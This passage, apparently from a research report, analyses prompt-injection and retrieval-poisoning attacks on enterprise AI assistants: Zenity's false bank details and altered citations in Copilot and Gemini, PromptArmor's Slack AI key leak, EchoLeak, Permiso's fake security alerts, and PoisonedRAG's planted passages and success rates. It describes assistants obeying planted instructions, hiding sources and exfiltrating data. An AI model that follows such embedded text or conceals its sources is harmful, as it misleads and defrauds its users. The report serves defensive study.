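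A genuine link makes the false answer more convincing to an employee who would reject an answer without one. But the employee can still expose the fraud by opening the file, which presumably contains the right account number. In Eve's case, opening the link would only have led Bob to Eve's report. The Black Hat attack therefore depends on the victim seeing the link but not opening it. Bargury and Sharbat evidently think most people don't open such links, since they remark sarcastically on a slide that of course we all check references every time.

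Altered links could also mislead auditors. Sharbat and Malka explain that Copilot's references carry over the original files' sensitivity labels, which show how confidential a document is, and that these labels appear in audit logs. If the answer cites the supplier file instead of the email, someone investigating the payment later may start with the wrong document. Torkura's (2025) slides on the ATLAS case, *AI Red Teaming Case Study*, list countermeasures for most of the techniques involved but none for manipulated citations. PromptRiskDB also lists no defence for this technique.

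An assistant could compare each account number in its answer with the file it cites and warn the user if the number isn't there. This wouldn't require solving the whole problem of embedded instructions. The check suits exact facts such as account numbers, but it would be harder to apply to a summary of several files, where sentences don't have to match a source word for word. It also wouldn't help if the answer cited the planted email, because that email contains the false number.

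### A false account in Gemini, and the vendors' replies

A year later, Zenity carried out a similar attack on Google's assistant, Gemini. Zenity Labs (2025) announced the research on 6 August 2025, and Bargury and Sharbat presented it at Black Hat. According to Zenity's write-up of the talk, *Pwn the Enterprise*, the user asks for a vendor's bank routing details and receives the attacker's instead. The attacker can plant the text that causes this by sending an email or a calendar invitation.

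The Gemini demonstration shows that the weakness isn't limited to Microsoft's product. It isn't evidence that planted details overrode real ones a second time, because it is unclear from the write-up whether Gemini also had access to the vendor's real details, or whether its answer linked to a genuine file.

Zenity also reports that its 2024 attacks still worked on Copilot, but the demonstration it lists isn't the one with the bank details. In this one, a user asks Copilot to summarize emails, and Copilot answers with a link to a phishing site, a page designed to steal passwords. Zenity says that it used a calendar invitation this time, for variety, but describes the demonstration as starting with an email. It also doesn't make clear whether the old wording worked unchanged or the researchers had to find new wording.

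Either possibility would be bad for Microsoft, though not equally so. If the old wording still worked, Microsoft had left a published attack open for a year. Otherwise, Microsoft had blocked that wording and the researchers had found another, as Bargury had predicted in 2024, when he estimated that replacing a blocked instruction would take minutes on average and a few hours at most.

According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, Zenity said that OpenAI and Microsoft had patched the weaknesses in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, and that the vendors had flagged the remaining ones as "won't fix". Those would include the weaknesses in Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the programming tool Cursor, and Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for sales staff.

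Zenity's own write-up is more cautious. It lists the Gemini and Copilot reports as closed tickets, more than 90 days old. A vendor may close a ticket because it has decided not to act, or because it already knows about the problem and is tracking it elsewhere. Salesforce closed its ticket for the second reason, so "won't fix" was wrong for at least that company. In the reply that Zenity reprints, Salesforce says that its engineers already knew of the weakness and were working to fix it. It later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, almost four weeks before the talk.

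Google disputed it too. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue". Google added that attackers rarely used the technique and that most work on it was academic. The claim of a fix is a strong one, given David C's doubts about a complete cure, and may mean only that Gemini now stops Zenity's examples and others like them. SecurityWeek doesn't report a retest by Zenity or anyone else, so readers must rely on Zenity's word that the attack worked and Google's that it no longer does.

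SecurityWeek quotes no reply from Microsoft about Copilot. Zenity has since tested web browsers with built-in AI, and vendors' responses were again mixed. CTech reported in August 2026 that some had issued fixes and others had argued that the behaviour was intended.

### Claims from a company that sells protection

Zenity sells security for the products it attacks. On its page *Remote Copilot Execution*, it tells visitors worried about Copilot that they have come to the right place, and cites Bargury's talk as proof of the danger. Zenity coined the title as a play on "remote code execution", an attack in which an outsider runs code on someone else's computer, which security teams treat as an emergency.

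Bargury defends the comparison by arguing that Copilot can search, browse and use plugins on the victim's behalf, so an outsider who controls its instructions controls those abilities too. His argument is reasonable for the demonstration in which Copilot finds sensitive data and sends it out through a web search. It fits the bank details demonstration less well, because Copilot only gives a wrong answer and the employee still has to make the payment. Zenity made this distinction for Gemini in its 2025 write-up, where it classed the attack as one that needs the user to take a harmful step.

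Some of Zenity's other claims go beyond its published tests. Bargury writes that an attacker can fully control every character of Copilot's answer and every reference it cites, but Sharbat and Malka had explained three days earlier that they could cite only sources in Copilot's context. Bargury also writes that he and his colleagues identified ten security mechanisms in Copilot and that none of them stopped the attack. He says that, as of 11 August 2024, Microsoft's Prompt Shields was among the controls that neither prevented nor detected it. If he's right, this is useful because Prompt Shields may not have been running in the ConfusedPilot tests, but he gives no test results for the individual mechanisms.

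None of the posts gives an attack success rate. Each demonstrated attack worked at least once, after an unknown number of attempts. The success rate matters a great deal to a company deciding how far to rely on Copilot, but less to a fraudster, who can send the email to many people and needs only one of them to pay.

Zenity's commercial interest doesn't make its findings false, and it did more than a company would if it only wanted to frighten customers. It reported the findings to Microsoft, and Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's staff were working very hard on the problem. It also published the failed test with Gamma Inc., in which Copilot gave the right answer. That is the only test in the series for which Zenity says plainly that Copilot had access to a genuine file containing the right answer.

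## Planted messages: Slack AI, EchoLeak and Copilot's email summaries

Zenity's fraudster needed only the victim's email address. Messages generally suit attackers because people expect to receive them from strangers, and nobody has to grant access to a folder first. Three other groups of researchers have planted messages, one in Slack and two in Copilot, with different aims from Zenity's. Two used a message to extract company secrets, which is a breach of confidentiality. The third mainly used one to show the reader a false warning, which is a breach of integrity. In security, integrity means keeping information free of unauthorized changes.

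An attack's aim affects what it can show about overrides. An attacker who wants to steal data needs the genuine document to reach the model, because it contains the data, whereas one who wants the assistant to give a false answer would prefer the model never to see it. Attacks that steal data are therefore good evidence that planted and genuine text can end up in the same prompt, but they rarely make the model choose between two answers.

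### A Slack channel with one member

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. Employees write in channels, which are private (invited members only) or public (open to everyone in the company's workspace). Slack AI uses the messages a user is allowed to read to answer that user's questions. These include messages in public channels the user has never joined, according to *Stanford Slack AI*, Stanford University's guidance for its users.

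*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor on 20 August 2024, showed how a dishonest colleague could exploit this. The victim, a developer, keeps an API key (a secret string that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but can't open that channel. He creates a public channel, remains its only member, and posts a message there instructing Slack AI to answer requests for the key with an error message and a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address.

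When the developer asks Slack AI for his key, the search finds both his message and the attacker's, and the model receives them together. Slack AI replies with the error message and the link. Willison (2024) points out in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the key leaves the company only if the developer clicks the link. The developer's browser then sends the link's address, which contains the key, to the attacker's web server.

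The attacker never breaks into the private channel, though the headline of ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* might suggest that he does. The attack doesn't break Slack's promise to customers that AI answers never contain anything the user couldn't otherwise see, because the developer was entitled to read both messages. Slack AI acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

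According to PromptArmor, the attacker doesn't need to know which secrets people keep in private channels. The demonstration doesn't fully support this, because the planted message named the service whose key the developer asked for. The attacker had to guess that somebody would ask for that key. PromptArmor points out that the search also found other messages about API keys, so a looser match might be enough, but it doesn't report trying one.

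### What the citations showed

Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel in its answer. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results, so a suspicious developer would have had to scroll further to find it. Unlike Eve's report, the message PromptArmor published contains no instruction to hide its source, so Slack AI seems to have omitted the citation without being told to.

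In a second demonstration, the attacker planted a message about the victim's manager. The victim asked Slack AI to summarize the manager's messages for the day and received a link to a phishing site. This time the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concludes that the citations were "fairly stochastic" (random). Users couldn't count on seeing the source, though two answers are too few to establish how often Slack AI omitted it.

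The first demonstration is better evidence about the competing document than any of Zenity's tests. The attacker didn't know the key, so Slack AI can only have taken it from the developer's message. The correct answer was therefore in the prompt, which rules out displacement, but Slack AI still replied to the developer that the message hadn't loaded.

This counts as a limited override. An instruction in a colleague's message suppressed a correct answer, but the attacker didn't offer a rival key, so the test doesn't show whether a false key could have replaced the real one. The second demonstration shows less, because PromptArmor doesn't say whether the manager had written anything that day. PromptArmor also gives no attack success rate for either demonstration, only its judgement that Slack AI was highly likely to follow instructions of this kind.

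### What Slack called intended behaviour

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information, then replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, and that it was "intended behavior" for all members of a workspace to be able to search for and read public messages, whether or not they had joined the channel.

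Slack was right that colleagues can read messages in public channels, but PromptArmor was complaining about what the attacker's message made Slack AI do with a private one. The confusion is understandable, since Willison found the attack a little hard to follow and PromptArmor later added a clarification to its post. PromptArmor also praised Slack's security team for replying quickly and trying to understand the problem.

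PromptArmor published its report the next day, and Slack changed its position at once. On 21 August, Slack (2024) said that it had deployed a patch the day before and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It said that someone with an account in the same workspace could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", phish users for certain data. The trade publication SC Media noted that Slack did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that it had patched the same issue, although the dates match.

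Slack didn't explain what the patch changed. Slack evidently kept the behaviour it had defended, because it still tells developers that a search can cover public channels the user hasn't joined. Its current guide lists measures to reduce the risk of embedded instructions and a filter for web addresses to prevent phishing. Another help page describes a setting that closes a channel to AI altogether. None of these pages connects the measures with the 2024 patch.

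A filter for web addresses could have kept the developer's key inside the company, but the planted message could still have made Slack AI show him the error instead of the right answer. An attacker who only wants Slack AI to state a false fact doesn't need a link.

It is also uncertain whether the attacker needs an account. On the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI began to use uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor warned that an outsider could embed an instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. This seems plausible, since Jane's Word file changed Copilot's answer in Zenity's first test. But PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it never tried this attack. SC Media asked Salesforce about the risk, but Salesforce did not answer that question.

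### One email from outside

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at the security startup Aim Security, published *EchoLeak*, which describes how a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. The attack required no account in the victim's organisation and no click.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains an embedded instruction. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Copilot follows the instruction and writes confidential data into its answer so that the employee's software sends the data to the attacker as soon as it displays the answer. The attack got past several of Microsoft's filters.

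Security specialists call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, but the employee still has to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans the user's emails in the background. In a later analysis by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, the employee asks a question before the email takes effect, which fits better with how a retrieval assistant works. This is hardly an obstacle for the attacker, since somebody who uses Copilot every day may well ask a question that brings up the email. Aim Labs also claims that the attack doesn't depend on any specific user behaviour.

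The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context. According to Aim Labs, this included the entire chat history, files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have had little reason to connect the answer with an outside message.

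Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further security issues in May. Microsoft completed the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim waited until 11 June to publish. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

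Gruss thought this was a very long time for a fix. He told Goldman that the problem was new, and that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Microsoft told her that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected and that customers didn't need to do anything. It also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Labs says that Copilot's default settings had probably put most organisations using it at risk. Both accounts can be true, since a company can be vulnerable for months without anyone attacking it.

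The Slack demonstration extracted data from a commercial product ten months before EchoLeak, although it required a click. Reddy and Gujral overlook it when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a commercial AI system. Aim Labs makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no click.

### What a leak reveals about overrides

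Aim Labs describes the result as a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". Integrity seems the wrong word, because Aim Labs demonstrated a loss of confidentiality. Neither Aim Labs nor Reddy and Gujral report an answer in which Copilot replaced a true fact with a false one. In Reddy and Gujral's illustrations, the readable part of the answer is an ordinary sentence about a project milestone. An attacker stealing data has good reason to leave the rest of the answer unchanged, since an obvious mistake might make the employee look more closely.

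EchoLeak therefore overrode Microsoft's rules about what Copilot may reveal, but there is no sign that it overrode a competing document. The confidential files weren't competing with the email, because Copilot had to read them correctly for the theft to succeed.

Still, EchoLeak makes Zenity's demonstration with the false bank details more credible. Both attacks require the model to receive an outsider's email together with internal files and to follow an instruction in that email. EchoLeak achieved this in January 2025, five months after Zenity's talk. Microsoft hadn't confirmed Zenity's result, but it acknowledged and fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak. EchoLeak doesn't show whether Copilot would report the email's account number instead of the real one.

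A fix for one attack may not help against the other. If Microsoft only blocks the route by which data leaves, the employee can still receive a false account number. Keeping outsiders' emails away from the model would help against both, but its answers would then ignore useful mail from customers and suppliers. Aim Labs notes that companies can configure Copilot in this way. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options of this kind, but Microsoft gave no details of the fix in its statement to Goldman. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a later flaw of the same kind, in June 2026.

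### A false security alert in a summary

The security company Permiso studied a simpler situation, in which someone asks Copilot to summarize an email they received. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, reports that text added to an email could change the summary. The attacker needed no access to the recipient's company beyond being able to send the email.

Here the user has already selected the planted document, so it doesn't have to outrank other documents. The same was true of Sharbat's first emoji test, but the setup is realistic with email because people often ask for a summary when they haven't read the message.

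Permiso compared three places where a user can ask for one:

| Where the user asked | What Copilot did |
|---|---|
| The "Summarize" button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program | Refused in the simplest test; in others it gave a normal summary, sometimes with fragments of the planted text |
| The Copilot chat pane in Outlook | Usually ignored the instruction or refused to answer, but sometimes complied, depending on the email program |
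| Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program | Tended to give a normal summary with the attacker's text added at the end |

Permiso doesn't state how many emails it tried, so we can't tell how much more often the attack worked in Teams. It also doesn't establish why the results differed. The three versions may have had different filters or sent the email to the model with different instructions.

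Permiso points out that most users think of Copilot as one product and will use whichever version gives them an answer. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook might try again in Teams, where the attack is more likely to work. Because the versions differ, the results from ConfusedPilot and Zenity's tests also may not hold for other versions of Copilot, even in the same week.

For its main demonstration, Permiso replaced its harmless test phrase with a false security alert. Copilot summarized the email normally, then added a notice that someone had signed in from an unrecognized device and a link for securing the account. An attacker can also hide the planted text from the human reader, so the email itself may look harmless.

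Andi Ahmeti, the researcher credited with the discovery, thinks the alert is more convincing in a summary than in an email. He told Underhill (2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*) that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but that this "skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". He may well be right, because the notice appears to come from Microsoft. But Permiso doesn't report testing how many users clicked on each version, so the size of the effect is unknown. Underhill adds that the findings don't indicate that attackers are using the method widely.

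### An addition rather than an override

Copilot still summarized the email's genuine content, but added a false claim underneath. Nothing in the email contradicted the claim, since a message about, say, a project meeting doesn't mention who has signed in to the recipient's account. The company's sign-in records could have contradicted it, but the user had asked only for a summary of the email, which didn't require Copilot to check them.

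In this respect the test resembles Zenity's example of the false chief executive, except that Permiso's email contained an instruction to present the false claim as a notice from Copilot. A good summary could have said that the email contained a security alert, so that the reader would know the claim came from the sender. Copilot's mistake was to omit that attribution.

To test for an override, Permiso would have needed to include a fact for the attacker to replace. For example, the email could have stated that an invoice was due in 30 days, with an embedded instruction to report 10 days. Or an earlier message in the thread could have contained a supplier's real account number. Permiso reports no such test, so of these planted messages, Zenity's email with the false bank details came closest to replacing one fact with another.

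The alert could also have been used to steal data. Permiso observed Copilot follow a planted instruction to look up the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague, and reports cases where the attacker's link contained recent internal conversations. If the user clicked the link, the attacker could receive that information. Permiso adds that theft isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the user's permissions, how the program displays links and the company's other protections.

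Microsoft took this possibility more seriously than the false alert itself. Its advisory on the flaw, *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), describes "authoritative‑looking phishing messages" that could lead users to a malicious site or cause them to leak data. It classifies the flaw as information disclosure, and rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as low. These ratings make sense for this attack, where the worst damage comes after the user clicks, but they would be a poor guide to an attack like Zenity's, where nothing leaks and all the harm comes from the false answer.

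Microsoft responded much faster than it did to EchoLeak. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished rolling out the patches on 11 March. Because Microsoft reproduced the problem, the basic finding has firmer support than ConfusedPilot's, even though Permiso doesn't publish a success rate.

It is less clear how much of the problem the patches removed. With EchoLeak, customers didn't have to do anything, but this time Microsoft required them to update the affected programs. It lists 20, including versions of Outlook, Teams and Word, nearly all for phones and tablets. According to Permiso, Microsoft had traced part of the problem to the way certain programs displayed content and handled links, so at least some of the repair probably concerns how answers appear on the screen. Permiso's page doesn't include a retest after the patches,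 so it doesn't show whether an email could still add a false sentence without a link to a summary, such as a new payment deadline. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a separate protection that looks for embedded instructions in incoming email.

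## PoisonedRAG: five planted passages among millions

The product demonstrations did not include success rates, and outsiders mostly had to infer which passages had reached the model. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the whole assistant themselves. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built retrieval assistants from existing models and search tools, planted false passages in databases of millions of texts, and counted how often the assistants gave the answers the researchers had chosen.

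PoisonedRAG first appeared online in February 2024, and the peer-reviewed version was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Much of the later research builds on it. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes it as the first systematic attack of its kind, and a survey, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), calls it an authoritative document in the field.

PoisonedRAG's main result is an attack success rate of 90 per cent with five planted passages per question. But in those tests the planted passages usually filled the retrieved set, leaving no genuine passages to contradict them. Other experiments in the study are better evidence of whether planted passages can override genuine ones, and their success rates are lower.

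### A question and a wrong answer

The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer to it. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. She adds N passages to the database and succeeds if the assistant names Cook when somebody asks the question.

Suppose she has M target questions. Call each question $Q_i$ and her chosen answer to it $R_i$. She wants a set of planted passages, $\Gamma$, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

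$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the original database, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the k passages that the search returns after the attacker adds the planted passages to $D$. The model answers the question from those passages. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the answer matches the attacker's and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

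The attacker can write to the database, but she can't read it or query the assistant's language model. She therefore has less information than Eve, who could copy the layout of Alice's report. Zou and colleagues suggest that she might edit Wikipedia, publish web pages or, in a company, be an insider. They didn't try any of these routes, but added the passages directly to their own copies of the databases.

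### Why each passage has two parts

PoisonedRAG derives two conditions for a planted passage. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be among the k passages that the search returns for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when that passage is the only one it receives.

Each planted passage has two parts, because one text can't always meet both conditions easily. The retrieval part brings the passage close to the question, and the generation part, about 30 words long, states the false answer as fact. A passage that only repeated the question would be very easy to find but wouldn't contain an answer, while a convincing false claim alone might be worded so differently from the question that genuine passages ranked above it.

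GPT-4 wrote the generation part. The researchers then gave a model only this text and asked it the question. If the model didn't return the false answer, GPT-4 wrote another version. Getting a version that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

The retrieval part depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever, the component that turns texts into vectors and ranks them. In the black-box setting she knows nothing about it, so she uses the question itself, since no text is more similar to a question than the question. In the white-box setting she has the retriever's internal parameters, as she might if the company uses a publicly available one, and a program adjusts the wording to bring its vector closer to the question's. (She doesn't know the inner workings of the assistant's language model in either setting.)

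The extra knowledge made little difference. On one question set, the white-box attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time and the black-box attack 99 per cent. Zou and colleagues suspect that the adjusted wording slightly damages the passage's meaning, and that repeating the question may help mislead the model. A company evidently can't rely on keeping its retriever secret for protection.

The attack usually worked better when the planted passages contained both the question and the false claim. On the Natural Questions dataset, it succeeded 3 per cent of the time with the question alone, 69 per cent with the false claim alone, and 97 per cent with both. On another dataset, HotpotQA, the false claim alone did just as well as both together, because the search found nearly all the planted passages even without the question.

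The researchers call their two conditions necessary, which is a little too strong. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, have since designed planted passages meant to work only in combination with a genuine passage. Such a passage would fail the generation condition but could still do harm.

The conditions aren't sufficient either. The generation condition tests a passage on its own, so a passage can meet it and still fail when the model also receives a document that contradicts it. One of the study's failed attacks targeted the question of who wrote the song "What Child Is This?". GPT-4 received a planted passage crediting John Newton and a genuine one crediting William Chatterton Dix, and it answered Dix.

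### The databases, the models and the scoring

The experiment used three public collections of questions, each with its own database:

| Question set | Where the texts come from | Texts in the database | Correct answers before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% |
| MS-MARCO | Web pages collected with Bing | 8,841,823 | 83% |

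Zou and colleagues drew 100 target questions from each set, in ten rounds of ten. All had short factual answers, such as the release date of the iPhone SE. GPT-4 made up the wrong answers, and the researchers checked by hand that they were wrong.

PoisonedRAG tested three retrievers and eight language models: Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an openly available chatbot. The default setup used PaLM 2 and a retriever called Contriever, with five planted passages per question (N = 5) and five retrieved passages given to the model (k = 5). The prompt told the model to answer briefly from the passages and, if they didn't contain the answer, to say that it didn't know.

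An attack counted as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This rule is easy to automate, and it rightly treats "Tim Cook" and "The CEO is Tim Cook" as the same answer. But it also counts replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. In one example from PoisonedRAG, the rule scored a success when GPT-4 said that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber had.

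To show how much this mattered, PoisonedRAG also reports success rates based on a manual reading of the answers to Natural Questions. The manual rate was 92 per cent for GPT-4, down from 97 under the rule, and 98 per cent for PaLM 2, up from 97. These differences are small, but the check covered tests with five planted passages, where the model seldom had a true answer as well as the false one. The rule could be much less reliable when the model has both. In the failed ConfusedPilot attack, Copilot's reply to Bob gave Eve's figures followed by Alice's, so the rule would have counted it as a success for Eve.

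### Success rates with five planted passages

These are the black-box results. The last column gives the average share of the five retrieved passages that the researchers had planted.

| Question set | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Range over all eight models | Planted share of the retrieved set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 97% | 88–97% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 93–99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 92% | 89–96% | 89% |

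The headline figure of 90 per cent fairly summarises the table. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and question set fall below it, and the lowest is 88 per cent. With the default model, attack success rates ranged from 83 to 100 per cent depending on the retriever.

The black-box attack succeeded somewhat less often against more elaborate assistants. Zou and colleagues tested two designs that assess the retrieved passages before relying on them, and the attack succeeded 73 to 87 per cent of the time. Against an agent, a model that works in steps and writes its own searches, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 58 per cent on HotpotQA and 52 per cent on MS-MARCO.

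The paper doesn't explain why the agent resisted better. One plausible reason is that the attacker built the planted passages around the user's question, whereas the agent searched for something shorter, such as the title of a television series. If so, assistants that rewrite a question before searching would gain some unintended protection.

### Five places and five planted passages

If the system retrieves k passages, an attacker needs k − r + 1 higher-scoring passages to displace the genuine passage ranked r. With k = 5, displacing the top-ranked one takes five. PoisonedRAG planted five by default, exactly enough to fill the retrieved set.

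The planted passages nearly always filled the retrieved set. On HotpotQA, the average set contained five planted passages and practically no genuine ones. The average was 4.8 planted passages on Natural Questions and about 4.5 on MS-MARCO. The 99 per cent rate on HotpotQA therefore shows what a model does when all the passages it receives support the same false answer. The prompt also included an instruction to answer from those passages, so a different answer would arguably have broken that instruction.

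This also explains why the size of the database matters little. The five planted passages were among 2.7 million texts, but they competed only with the genuine passages closest to the question. Adding a million texts about other subjects doesn't change which passages rank highest. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a Wikipedia database of 21 million texts, the black-box success rates were 94 to 100 per cent. A company with ten million files is no safer than one with ten thousand unless the additional files deal with the same question.

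The size of the retrieved set matters much more. Five planted passages would more than fill Copilot Studio's three places, but would leave room for 20 genuine ones in an application that used all 25 results from Microsoft's Retrieval API. An attacker could plant 25, but a file that repeatedly covered the same question would look odd to anyone who opened it.

Displacement may also explain why PoisonedRAG's false passages worked without an instruction, while the false content in ConfusedPilot failed until Eve added one. PoisonedRAG compared its false passages with an embedded instruction to give the chosen answer, and the false passages did better on all three question sets. The instruction succeeded 62 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 71 per cent on MS-MARCO and 93 per cent on HotpotQA. It did worst on the two sets where the search found fewer of the passages containing it. Eve's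 report shared the prompt with Alice's, whereas PoisonedRAG's false passages made up nearly all the retrieved text, so they didn't need an instruction to suppress competing content.

### When genuine passages stay in the prompt

Success rose with the number of planted passages, N, until N reached k, then levelled off. When the researchers held N at five and raised k above five, success fell because the extra retrieved passages were genuine.

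The most useful figures for judging overrides are in an appendix that Zou and colleagues published only with the preprint. They fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, so that the results no longer depended on whether the search had found them. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
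| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack still succeeded about half the time with a single planted passage among four genuine ones. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how often a planted passage overrides correct information. The other four were genuine only in that nobody had planted them, and the paper doesn't report how many contained the right answer. Of Dana's three passages, for instance, only the records policy would have contradicted a false retention period.

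Before the attack, the assistant answered 70 of the 100 Natural Questions correctly. Even if all 30 that it got wrong were among the attack's 48 successes, the planted passage also succeeded on 18 questions that the assistant could otherwise answer. The same subtraction gives rough minimums of 34 for HotpotQA and 27 for MS-MARCO. The true numbers are probably higher, since the attack is unlikely to have worked on every question that the assistant was already getting wrong.

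Some of these cases may not be overrides, though. The planted passage took one of the five places and could have displaced the only passage with the answer. The model may also have learned some of the answers in training, in which case the search may not have found any competing document.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. If so, a single planted passage could succeed only when none of the other four had the answer. The minimums above suggest that this condition is too strict, but the table can't confirm that because it doesn't show how many retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

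Tests that retrieve more passages come closer to showing whether planted passages can override genuine ones in the same prompt. With 50 passages retrieved and five planted (k = 50, N = 5), the planted passages can displace only genuine ones that would have ranked 46th to 50th, so any reasonably relevant genuine passage stays in the prompt. On HotpotQA, the black-box attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time.

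The attack succeeded on 99 per cent of questions with k = 5, and still succeeded on about two in five when the five false passages were among 50. HotpotQA may favour the attacker, because its questions often require the model to combine facts from two articles. The planted passages repeat the question and answer it directly, so the model doesn't need to combine them.

### How far the scoring inflates the rates

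Dahal and Xiong's study, published in October 2026, suggests that the automatic scoring matters most in these mixed cases. They repeated the attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, again with Contriever and five retrieved passages. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They searched each reply for the attacker's answer, as the original study did, and also used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether the reply endorsed that answer.

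By the original rule, the HotpotQA results closely matched the earlier ones. One planted passage succeeded on 60 of the 100 questions, and five succeeded on 96. But when GPT-4o mini graded the replies with one planted passage, it classed only 35 as endorsing the false answer and another nine as uncertain. On Natural Questions, the count for one planted passage fell from 64 to 42.

Some of the matches had nothing to do with the attack. Dahal and Xiong also added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt. On HotpotQA, with no planted passages in the database, the warning reduced the number of replies containing the attacker's answer by 13, so at least 13 of the 100 replies without the warning must have contained that answer. This could easily happen if, for example, a question asks which of two films came out first and the reply mentions both.

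The original study seems to have had fewer accidental matches. In one of the attacks it tested, the search never retrieved the planted passages, and the attacker's answer still appeared in 1 to 2 per cent of replies. That figure doesn't show how many of the study's one-passage successes were replies that mentioned both answers. If the proportion was similar to Dahal and Xiong's, a single planted passage made the model give the attacker's answer as the correct one about a third of the time, rather than half.

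Such a reply isn't harmless, but it gives the user a chance to notice the conflict. Dahal and Xiong's method also records whether the retrieved passages included genuine supporting evidence, which the original table doesn't show.

### Newer models

The 2025 peer-reviewed version used the same eight models as the preprint, all now several generations old. Llama-3-8B is newer, but it dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the models behind current commercial assistants.

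*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG with one planted text, and several other attacks, on eight models from four vendors, and found that success depended strongly on the model. *Architecture Matters* cites an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks in which assistants based on Anthropic's Claude resisted much better than others.

Recent models can still be vulnerable to similar attacks. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a different poisoning attack and reports success rates of 47 per cent on GPT-5.3, 60 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93 per cent on Llama 4. These rates come from only 15 trials per model (7, 9 and 14 successes), so they are very weak evidence that GPT-5.3 is more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

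A better model should help most when a genuine passage is also in the prompt, because it can detect the contradiction and report it. It is less clear how a better model would help when all five passages are false. It might reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI based on its training data, but that data doesn't cover how long Dana's company keeps its call recordings.

### Short questions about public facts

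That example points to a limitation of the experiment. Zou and colleagues mention company databases as a target but tested only public text, and a model may already know much of what is in Wikipedia from its training. In another failed attack, all the retrieved passages were planted, but GPT-3.5 still gave the correct name of a chemical. The planted text had mentioned the correct name while claiming it was out of date, and the researchers think the model's prior knowledge also contributed. Such knowledge wouldn't protect an employee asking about an internal rule.

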